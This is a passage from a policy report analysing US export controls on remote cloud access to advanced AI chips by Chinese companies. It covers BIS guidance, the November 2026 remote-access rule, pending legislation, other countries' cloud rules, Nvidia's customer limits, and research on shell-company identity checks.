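In new guidance issued with the May announcement, BIS warned that exporters might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use their chips to train models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes this guidance as a possible trigger for BIS's "catch-all" controls, which apply to dangerous uses of goods that might not otherwise need a license. BIS also told exporters to watch for buyers with no history of purchasing such chips, and for large data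 centers that could not show they had enough power and cooling to run them.

The guidance told exporters to consider tenants, but it required a license only if both conditions held. A Chinese company that trained a shopping assistant or an ordinary chatbot in Malaysia did not meet the second. An exporter that knew about the Chinese tenant could therefore ship the chips, unless it also knew of a military or weapons use. Chinese firms kept renting abroad, and most of the reported deals date from after May 2025.

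### Conditions on buyers of the H200

In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The customer check was unusual because the buyer itself might be a cloud company. Applicants had to show that the Chinese recipient screened its own customers and could prevent unauthorized remote access. They also had to identify remote users linked to certain countries of concern, such as Iran and Russia. These conditions applied to each licensed sale, regardless of how much computing power a remote user wanted.

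The Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or assemble servers with these chips, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, and both run large clouds with many customers. The customer checks would have been difficult to verify. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official permission, and American inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit, so American officials might never see even well-kept records.

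The conditions have had little or no practical test because Nvidia has halted H200 shipments to China. Congress may still add to them. The July version of the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip sales to China, would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before approving licenses, that such exports won't facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

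### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate renting itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A bipartisan group of senators had introduced their own version a month earlier, and the two texts differ considerably.

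| | U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* | U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| To what | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, the main list of controlled goods |
| Through what | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services only |
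| Risk that the commerce secretary must find | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

Neither text requires a provider to identify its customers or sets a computing threshold. BIS would have to do both by regulation. Providers would still need to do some checking in practice, because they can't refuse forbidden customers without knowing who they are. This applies especially to the House version, which covers negligent access, so a provider that never checked its customers might be at fault under a future BIS rule. For criminal cases, however, the House text keeps the existing standard of intent.

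The bill would also reach further than the November 2026 rule, which doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States. Both versions of the bill would let BIS regulate a customer in Shanghai who rents chips in Virginia. The Senate version doesn't cover access from inside the United States, so a Chinese company could try to get around this by sending its engineers there to log in.

The main published criticism of the Senate text is that its definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow. It covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents more or less bare machines and installs its own software. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that a customer could instead train its model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and most of the software. IAPS would add such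 platforms but keep the limit to the Commerce Control List.

This gap is probably small for the biggest training runs, because most of the renters described earlier wanted whole clusters, which are infrastructure under any definition. Managed platforms matter more for adapting existing models. A provider might also relabel a cluster as a platform by adding a thin layer of software, and a court would then have to decide which it was.

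The words "has demonstrated" could limit the Senate bill more than its definition of infrastructure does. The bill's examples of risk include training a model that makes biological weapons much easier to build or one that evades human control. Read literally, the bill would let BIS act only after the use of a chip had shown such a risk, and by then the model might already exist. BIS could argue that earlier models have shown the danger of the chips in general, but a company that lost business might challenge that in court.

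The House version has the opposite problem because it seems to cover finished software that customers use online, which could let BIS restrict access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS notes that the government has already tried something similar, in a letter requiring the AI developer Anthropic to get licenses before exporting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. It isn't clear whether existing law lets BIS restrict online use of a model. IAPS thinks Congress could settle the question in the bill if it sets careful limits.

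The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July, according to Freshfields, and no vote had been reported by early December. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress convenes on January 3, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Parts of the idea may become law by another route. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland writes that Senator Dave McCormick, the lead sponsor of the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, backed this language, and that congressional leaders agreed to put it in the annual defense bill. Accounts of the details vary. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access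 to them, while Eastland describes a sales ban of at least 18 months. Neither mentions a general duty to identify customers.

### Voluntary reporting

The Cloud Security Act would require less of providers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced it on June 26, 2026. According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity they needed to do so. Companies may worry that a report would breach privacy law or a customer's contract.

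The bill requires no checks and sets no threshold. It could still be useful, because a provider that notices a strange customer currently has to weigh the risk of a lawsuit against a vague public benefit. But a provider that profits from not checking its customers would have nothing to report, so the reports would come mostly from companies that already do. News reports in early December did not list the bill among those for the defense bill.

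### What host countries require

India has required cloud providers to record customers' identities since 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Japan, the European Union and the Gulf states don't appear to have a comparable general requirement, although each has related rules.

Malaysia has licensed cloud providers since 2022 and requires a permit to re-export AI chips, but neither rule applies to a tenant who only uses the chips remotely.

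Singapore tightened its cybersecurity law in 2024 to require major cloud and data center companies to meet security standards and report serious incidents. These duties protect customers from attacks but don't require companies to vet customers. Singapore's most effective tool has been its fraud law, which makes it a crime to lie to a server supplier about the end user. Prosecutors have used it against hardware buyers, and it could also apply to a renter that deceived its provider, though it doesn't help if the provider never asked about the end user.

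Indonesia requires online service providers, including cloud providers, to register with the government and to give officials access to systems or data for supervision and law enforcement. Officials could probably ask Indosat about INF Tech, but they would first need a reason to, because the rules don't require providers to report foreign tenants unprompted.

Japan's money-laundering law requires banks, and even companies that rent out mailboxes or forward telephone calls, to verify their customers' identities, but it doesn't require this of cloud providers. Datasection knows its customer, NauNau Japan, but no Japanese law seems to require it to publish or report the name of the company behind NauNau.

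The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on developers. A company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The threshold is a tenth of the American one from 2023. The duty applies to models on the European market, and cloud providers don't have to check who is training. Moonshot wanted its European clusters to run finished models, so renting them would not by itself have led to a report. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online marketplaces verify their sellers' identities, but it doesn't require cloud providers to do the same for their customers.

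The Gulf states check customers mostly because American licenses require it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s (a Blackwell model) for each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. Both companies want many more chips, which gives them good reason to comply and gives Washington influence without a new local law. That influence weakens once a company has enough chips or can buy good ones from China. Outsiders can't judge the checks because the full terms are not public.

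### Regimes and gaps

| Regime | Who checks whom | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 | Nobody | None | Narrowed by the November 2026 rule | Chinese firms could rent chips they could not buy |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Cloud providers check their largest customers | GPT-4's training total, later 10^26 operations | Proposal only | Small jobs and foreign providers |
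| Commerce proposal of January 2024 | American providers and their resellers identify foreign customers | None for identity, 10^26 operations for training reports | Apparently never final | Foreign clouds that own their chips |
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS and exporters check recipients of chips | 26.9 million TPP a year per company without a license, in most countries | Never enforced, now rescinded | The recipient's tenants |
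| BIS guidance of May 2025 | Exporters check data centers | Knowledge of a weapons or military intelligence use | Largely overtaken by the November 2026 rule | Commercial work for Chinese firms |
| H200 license conditions | Chinese buyers check their remote users | None | Nvidia has halted shipments | Verification inside China |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS would decide | BIS would decide | Passed by the House, no reported Senate vote | No duty to identify customers, and a narrow Senate definition |
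| Cloud Security Act | Providers may report suspicious customers | None | Introduced | Careless providers have nothing to report |
| EU AI Act | Developers report their own models | 10^25 operations | In force | Renters that don't sell models in Europe |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Japan | No general duty on cloud providers | None | Related laws in force | Tenants stay unknown unless someone investigates |
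| Gulf licenses | Local companies, under American conditions | Set in each license | In force, terms mostly unpublished | Depends on continued demand for American chips |

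## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

For nearly eighteen years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told cloud providers that renting out computing power was not an export. In November 2026 it gave up much of that position for customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on publication on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

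The Treasury Department and the president's National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen that happen before. A briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the press release's statement as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS still has to enforce the rule, although it did not write it.

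### What needs a license

The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or a server that contains one, needs a license if they know it is going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same applies to re-exporting the chip from one foreign country to another or handing it over within a foreign country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the processing performance of all the chips in question. These companies are the ones headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. BIS decides on license applications case by case.

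The limit applies to a data center's covered customers taken together. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 40 B200s in the same building, their 400 chips come to 14.4 million TPP, and the next supplier of chips to that building needs a license even though each start-up is far below the limit.

The rule counts data centers as one if they share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. A provider can't stay under the limit by putting 200 B200s in Jakarta and 200 in Osaka if its Chinese customers use them as a single pool. Sites with no such link count separately, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

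According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data center also needs a license when its customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. The data center would therefore still need a license to serve a Tokyo intermediary with no Chinese owners that was acting for a Chinese user, if it had reason to know about the arrangement.

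An older provision, the foreign direct product rule, lets the US government regulate chips that Taiwanese factories make and Malaysian companies own. It covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip stays under US rules when built into a foreign server. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are normally exempt from US export rules, but sellers who know that a server will go to a restricted data center can't use that exemption.

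### Later changes and existing tenants

A chip may work for six years, and a data center may change tenants several times in that period. An operator could import 1,000 B200s for Japanese customers and rent them to a Chinese company the following summer. The operator would then need a license, because BIS treats the change of use as an "in-country transfer" even though no chip has moved. This requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and sellers must warn every recipient about it.

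WilmerHale points out that data centers run by American companies get no exception. Oracle would therefore need a license to rent 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia to Tencent, just as a local provider would.

Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those without one "face future export restrictions". This is the least clear part of the rule. It applies to a "significant volume" of computing power without defining the term, although A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the same limit of 12 million TPP (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS has not identified the prohibition that these licenses would lift. An operator that keeps its Chinese tenants after February 17 without a license might therefore be breaking the law, or might only be risking its supply of new chips.

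Sellers have a shorter grace period. Shipments already on their way on November 19 may go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, by December 19.

### The exception for recommendation systems

A supplier can provide computing power for a "commercial recommender system" without a license if it files a report with BIS. The rule defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. ByteDance's video feed is an example. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify.

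This is the only part of the rule that depends on what a customer does with the chips, and it is the hardest to check. The same B200 can rank videos and later train a language model. Providers generally say they don't look at what customers run, so in most cases the supplier would have to pass on the tenant's own description. The word "exclusively" at least makes a false description easy to prove if an investigator obtains the records.

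ByteDance wanted its planned Malaysian chips for research and for its business with foreign customers, which would probably not qualify for the exception. But it also runs one of the world's largest recommendation systems. It could move that work onto rented chips abroad under the exception and use its chips in China for training.

### Five countries and a warning to the rest

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who the tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. It will weigh national security, how well the country's export controls work and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

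Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement, as long as the supplier files a monthly report. The report lists the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date. Amazon can therefore still equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one.

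Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless only preapproved companies take part, but A&O Shearman says that BIS will presume approval.

BIS also said that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. These countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system, while the people and companies involved could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans. Malaysia, for example, now has a reason to make data centers disclose their users, since it has much more to lose from American import restrictions than from a disclosure law. But the threat covers only evasion of this rule, so BIS would have no grounds to punish a country that lets anyone except Chinese companies rent anonymously.

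Other provisions cover Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Without these provisions, a Chinese company that lost access to rented chips might have ordered its own from a foundry in another country. Foreign chip factories and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the controls. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who can't qualify as "authorized" and must get individual approval if they don't already have it.

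By formally ending the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule also removes a control on the export of model weights.

### How sellers have to check tenants

The rule relies on those who sell chips to data centers and does not directly order the data centers to identify their customers. A seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" of a restricted use, and in US export law knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable. A note to section 744.24 sets out what a seller needs in order to claim that it lacked knowledge.

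Suppose a server maker has an order for 1,000 B200s from a data center in Osaka:

1. The server maker asks the data center for the results of its own customer checks. It must be able to give them to BIS later.
2. The checks have to show whether anyone in China, Macau or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers.
3. If some customers have such owners, the server maker adds up the computing power that they use, or will use, at this site and at any linked ones.
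4. If the total is above 12 million TPP, the server maker applies for a license.
5. If the total is below the limit, it can ship the servers with a notice that a later change of use will need BIS's permission.
6. If the data center refuses to answer or can't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a restricted use. The sale can't go ahead without a license unless the server maker resolves the doubt.

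The presumption in the last step is the most important difference from earlier proposals. Under the May 2025 guidance, a seller that knew little about a data center's tenants was fairly safe. Now that ignorance counts against the seller, as does a provider's policy of never asking customers who they are.

The arrangement also covers companies that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have left out, such as Datasection, Indosat and Aolani, because they all buy Nvidia chips. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the racks, so it could hardly have claimed not to know who the tenant was.

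Law firms differ slightly on who counts as Chinese. The license requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the note on customer checks refers to direct or indirect ownership or control. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Holland & Knight thinks that sellers now have to consider control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and says the rule covers any company that people in a listed country own or control. On that reading, the rule would cover a Singapore start-up whose founder lives in Shanghai, but it might not if only the location of the headquarters matters.

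The checks still depend on how thoroughly the data center does them. The newly registered Malaysian company that held the four engineers' lease in 2025 would have passed any check that looked only at the company register.

### The limit in hardware

National Law Review worked out how many units of common hardware it takes to exceed 12 million TPP.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
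|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 333 B200s is small by industry standards. Under the assumptions used earlier, it draws less than 0.7 megawatts, while the guidance of May 2025 focused on data centers above 10 megawatts. Renting it would cost about $17.5 million a year at $6 per chip-hour. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a license.

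Every reported rental with a known number of chips exceeds the limit, most by a wide margin. The table counts Blackwell chips of unknown type as B200s.

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four engineers' employer, Malaysia | 300 servers, assumed to hold eight H100s each | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Moonshot AI, Europe (under discussion) | 8,000 | 288 million | 24 |
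| Tencent, through Datasection | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, through Aolani (planned) | 36,000 | 1,296 million | 108 |
| Tencent, through Oracle | 100,000, assumed to be H100s | 1,583 million | 132 |

Two of these figures could be too low. If 10,000 of Datasection's chips are B300s, as its orders suggest, the whole cluster is 60 times the limit. If Oracle's GPUs are B200s, Tencent's rental is 300 times the limit. Tencent may rent only part of what Datasection owns, but renting even a tenth of that cluster would require a license.

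Because the customers in these cases are Chinese, the rule covers all of them wherever the chips are. An operator could keep such a customer without a license only by cutting the rental to a few hundred chips, too few to train a flagship model.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The dispute is over how far the main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, reaches. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of its existing ones. The control formally requires a license for the chips, which do move when sold, based on what will happen to them afterwards. US export law has long worked this way for weapons. For example, a seller may need a license for an ordinary pump if it knows the pump is going to a nuclear program.

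The opposing case rests largely on BIS's own record. WilmerHale points to the old advice that renting out computing capacity falls outside the export rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers from Congress, but it has now acted without the Senate passing the bill. The law firm Wiley takes a middle position, that the rule doesn't on its face entirely overturn the old advice but considerably narrows the exemption it gave cloud providers.

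BIS has a strong legal case for regulating new sales. If it can refuse a license for a chip going to Shanghai, it can probably also attach a condition about tenants to a chip going to Osaka. Its case is weaker when a foreign operator already owns the chips and only changes tenants. Nothing crosses a border and nobody hands over a chip, so calling the change a "transfer" stretches the word. The case for the 90-day deadline is weaker still, because many of the operators concerned received their chips lawfully under the rules of the time.

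A court may never decide the question. The 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute that companies usually use to challenge federal rules, so a plaintiff would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. Providers that depend on Nvidia also have little reason to sue the agency that licenses their future orders. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, most of the dispute about future rentals will end.

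### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

In the preamble to the new rule, BIS also interprets an older provision in a way that could be more expensive for the industry, because it applies to past exports. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a license for exporting advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Most people took this to mean chips that a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary would receive. BIS maintains that the control has always extended to exports on behalf of such a company, including cases where the company is the main remote user of a data center, which it defines as using more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS advises anyone in violation to submit a voluntary disclosure.

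The wording supports BIS's interpretation. "For" is broader than "to", and if a company orders chips because a Chinese client has agreed to rent all of them, it is natural to say that the company bought them for the client. The new limit would also make little sense if a Chinese company could fill an entire data center without a license as long as the building was small enough.

Lawyers outside the government are mostly sceptical. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, and mocks BIS for discovering a ban that has supposedly existed for three years. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 remained in place throughout that period. BIS's claim is also hard to reconcile with its guidance of May 2025, in which it told exporters that they might need a license if a Chinese tenant's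 models would serve weapons or military intelligence. If most large rentals to Chinese companies had already needed a license whatever their purpose, BIS would have had good reason to mention it then.

The critics have the better argument on the evidence so far, at least where exporters relied on published advice. This may not help those exporters much in practice, because BIS can refuse licenses to a company it distrusts without proving a violation, and a company that makes a voluntary disclosure concedes the point in dispute.

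Liability would depend on how BIS measures "total". INF Tech apparently used every chip in the 32 racks that Indosat bought, but those racks may provide only a small part of the Jakarta building's computing power. Aolani planned to grow 25-fold, mostly for ByteDance, and would have failed the test however BIS measured the total. Oracle could rent 100,000 GPUs to Tencent and stay below half if it had enough other customers at the same sites.

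The old and new controls therefore restrict different providers. A data center with 100 B200s that rents 60 of them to a Chinese start-up is far below the new limit, but on BIS's reading it has been a forbidden destination since 2023. A huge campus that rents 5 percent of its chips to Chinese companies passes the old test but can easily exceed the new limit.

### Nvidia's own limit

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the rule came out. In early November it told data center companies that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Nvidia gave the requirement verbally and applied it only to future contracts. One provider complained that it would "definitely hurt business".

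Accounts differ on what Nvidia counted. Udinmwen describes a share of revenue, while Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, cites CNBC's report that Nvidia refused to sell to customers that rented out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. These measures can give different results. A provider that rents 45 percent of its chips to Chinese customers, at a price 30 percent above what others pay, would get more than half of its rental revenue from them.

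Nvidia's limit closely matches the 50 percent test that BIS announced about ten days later as its reading of the 2023 rule. Nvidia may have known about that reading in advance, or its lawyers may have reached it on their own. A customer that met Nvidia's limit could still be far above the new rule's limit. With 10,000 B200s, for example, it could have rented up to 4,900 to Chinese companies, nearly 15 times what the rule now allows without a license.

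Sellers became much stricter after the rule came out. Singh reports that companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds to drop all their Chinese customers if they wanted more chips, even if those customers used only part of their capacity. BIS would let a data center rent 333 B200s to Chinese companies, but the sellers allow none. That is understandable, because the presumption of knowledge makes a seller liable for mistakes, and it can't easily tell whether a customer's Chinese tenants are using 300 chips or 400. Checking that a customer has no Chinese tenants is much simpler.

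Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on November 26. Reuters' *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* says that Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt, and that it was unclear whether it would be temporary. Brazil needs the same licenses but was not on the reported list.

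### Reactions up to early December

Providers in Southeast Asia mostly complain that they don't know how to comply. A cloud executive quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* said, "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," and called the result "sheer chaos". The executive added that the 90 days were running and nobody knew how to apply for a license.

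Aolani seems to have been hit hardest among the companies in the reported deals. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia amid scrutiny over China links*, some bankers who had agreed to finance its project for ByteDance stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance might drop the deal. The lenders reacted faster than any regulator could have, because the risk that the chips might not arrive was reason enough to stop, whether or not BIS had the legal authority.

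Sellers have been looking for new buyers for GPUs meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. Investors in neoclouds, already worried about whether the AI boom would last, have become more nervous. Nvidia has warned its customers that the Remote Access Security Act would give the government wider power over cloud services and could expose providers and their clients to legal action.

Host governments are in an awkward position. Malaysia's trade minister responded by asking for a list of Nvidia's buyers, which suggests that the government wants to cooperate but currently can't. *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, a brief item by Leon, reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures but doesn't describe them. China could press its companies to buy domestic chips, as it did after the dispute over the H20, or make it harder for Nvidia to do business in the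 markets where it may still sell.

American officials present the rule as closing a loophole. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that it was meant to stop indirect access through smuggling via Southeast Asia or remote use of data centers in third countries.

### Renters from other countries

The license duty depends on where a customer has its headquarters and who owns or controls it, not on why it is renting. Suppose a French company could buy 1,000 governed B300s but rents the same number in Japan because it doesn't want a regulator to be able to check them. The seller of the chips in Japan asks whether any customer has Chinese owners, learns that none does, and completes the sale without a license. The rule doesn't require anyone to find out whether the French company is doing something dangerous.

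The French company could get into difficulty only through its clients. If it supplied models to a Chinese firm, its use of the data center might count as indirect access. The Japanese provider therefore has a reason to ask about the company's clients, but still no reason to ask about its work.

BIS can also write to individual companies to require a license for particular shipments. That power concerns the same use by Chinese and other listed companies, so BIS couldn't use it against the French renter without a new rule.

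The rule gives Brazilian companies a new reason to rent. A Brazilian bank that wants to own 1,000 B200s now needs an American license, which brings delay and disclosure. But it can rent the same chips from an American cloud company in São Paulo, or from a provider in Spain, without applying for anything. Unlike ByteDance, the bank is a lawful buyer, and it would be renting to avoid an American check on owners. If many such companies in the five countries switch from buying to renting over the next year, that would be the first good evidence that governance pushes lawful buyers toward rented computing power.

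The effect is probably small at today's prices. In the earlier example, renting 1,000 B200s for three years cost about $96 million more than owning them, and few banks would pay that much to avoid applying. The effect could be larger for a company that has to wait a year for an answer, or that BIS turns down.

The customer checks could have a use beyond China. Once data centers have to know who owns their customers, a government could watch other renters by changing only the list of customers to look for. But BIS asks for less than Egan and Heim did in 2023. A data center can satisfy the sellers by showing that its customers have no owners in the listed countries, without recording what the computing power is for. Ownership records alone are of little help in finding a dangerous project by a company from an unlisted country.

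### Data centers in the United States

The new control covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't apply to chips in US data centers. National Law Review notes that a Chinese company can still rent any amount of computing power there without the provider needing a license under this rule. The US government may be less concerned about this than about rentals abroad because it can subpoena an American provider and can order it to cut off a customer under other laws. Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer third countries because they fear American intelligence, which would make them less likely to move to US data centers in large numbers. Those with no other source of chips may do so anyway.

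American data centers also leave a different kind of gap. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms only on exported chips, and Nvidia's compulsory tracking applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. A foreign company that objects to governed hardware but not to American oversight could therefore rent ungoverned chips in America. Most companies that dislike governed chips presumably dislike American oversight too, so this route would suit only those that object to the device itself, for example because they fear someone might hack its tracking function.

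### Other chips and smaller amounts

The new control doesn't apply to chips that US export rules don't cover. The main candidates are Huawei's Ascend chips, though BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could break its rules because their makers had probably relied on American technology. That warning would be difficult to enforce against a data center in Malaysia that buys nothing from American suppliers. The shortage of Chinese chips limits this workaround for now, but Tan's argument that customer checks push providers toward them is stronger once a provider can lose its Nvidia supply for accepting a Chinese tenant.

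Smaller rentals are legal under the new control. Under the earlier assumptions, a cluster of 333 B200s would need about ten months at full speed to perform as many operations as the training of GPT-4. At realistic speeds it would take two years or more, so nobody would choose to train a leading model this way. But the same cluster could adapt a published model in days, or serve a finished one to a large number of users.

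Customers can also still split work among unconnected providers, because each provider counts only its own customers, including those at linked sites, and nobody adds up the totals. For now, the sellers' refusal to supply anyone with Chinese tenants is a stronger barrier than the legal limit, but sellers could relax it if demand weakens and they have chips to spare.

### Can BIS enforce it?

Before the rule gave BIS more work, Avellar described it as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. Officials now have to process licenses for five countries, decide on existing tenants by mid-February, read monthly reports from suppliers of American companies, and look into data centers anywhere in the world. They also have to defend a text that other departments wrote.

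The design reduces the burden by leaving the daily checks to sellers. Only a few companies make or assemble advanced AI servers in large numbers, and most of them depend on access to Nvidia. That explains why they cut off customers within days, before BIS had punished anyone. The weakness is that sellers get their information from the data centers, and some may prefer not to press them too hard. Aivres, for example, has a blacklisted Chinese company among its indirect owners.

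A provider that already has all the chips it needs is harder to influence. It may own 5,000 B200s, have a Chinese tenant who pays well and see no reason to order more for three years. Its only legal obligation is the change-of-use or 90-day duty, the parts of the rule with the weakest legal basis. If BIS put it on the Entity List, its chips would keep running, but it would lose repairs, spare parts and software support from American suppliers, and perhaps its lenders, so the threat still has some force.

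BIS also needs to find the tenant. It took about 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed to put the company on the Entity List, even though Megaspeed was one of the most visible companies in the business. A tenant that hides behind a local shell company and rents 1,000 chips from a provider that never needs to buy more could finish several training runs in that time.

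## Tests of whether customer checks work

Hardly anyone has tested customer checks on companies that rent out AI chips. The US rule of November 2026 has been in force for only a few weeks, and earlier US proposals never took effect. The closest evidence comes from other businesses whose customers may want to hide: agents who set up companies, Indian internet services that must record who their users are, and web hosts that tolerate criminals.

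### Shell companies

A shell company has no business of its own, but it can sign leases and hold bank accounts. Agents sell shell companies online for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, often within days. The Financial Action Task Force requires governments to be able to find the person behind any company, so in practice agents have to check who is buying. In a project called Global Shell Games, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as buyers to find out whether agents do this.

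In 2010 and 2011, researchers posing as customers searched the web for agents who set up companies and wrote to 3,773 of them, according to Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*. The 21 invented customers were consultants who said they wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked what setting up a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers approached each agent twice, at least three months apart, and the agents did not know that anyone was recording their answers. An agent passed if it wanted a certified copy of an identity document, usually a passport, passed in part if it accepted an ordinary copy, and failed if it wanted no document.

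Of 7,146 approaches, 4,365 got no answer, 747 got a refusal and 1,418 got a request for identity papers. The other 616, or 22 percent of the replies, got an offer of a company with no identification required. About another quarter of the replies asked for papers but not for proper proof, so 48 percent of replies broke the international standard, according to Zimmerman in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

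Rich countries did worse than tax havens. On average, a customer would have had to write to more than 25 agents in tax havens to get one offer of an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Agents in the United States ignored 78 percent of the emails, probably because many of them serve only local customers. But of the 660 American replies, 274 offered a company without identification and only 62 asked for any papers. Findley and colleagues think tax havens did better because the United States and other large countries had pressed them to tighten their laws, while doing less at home.

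These averages count an unanswered email as a success, so an agent that never answers foreign emails scores as well as one that checks passports. They also overstate the obstacle, because a determined customer needs only one careless agent. If agents' answers were independent of each other, a customer who wrote to 25 of them would have had a 90 percent chance of at least one anonymous offer at the worldwide failure rate, and a chance of up to 64 percent even in the tax havens.

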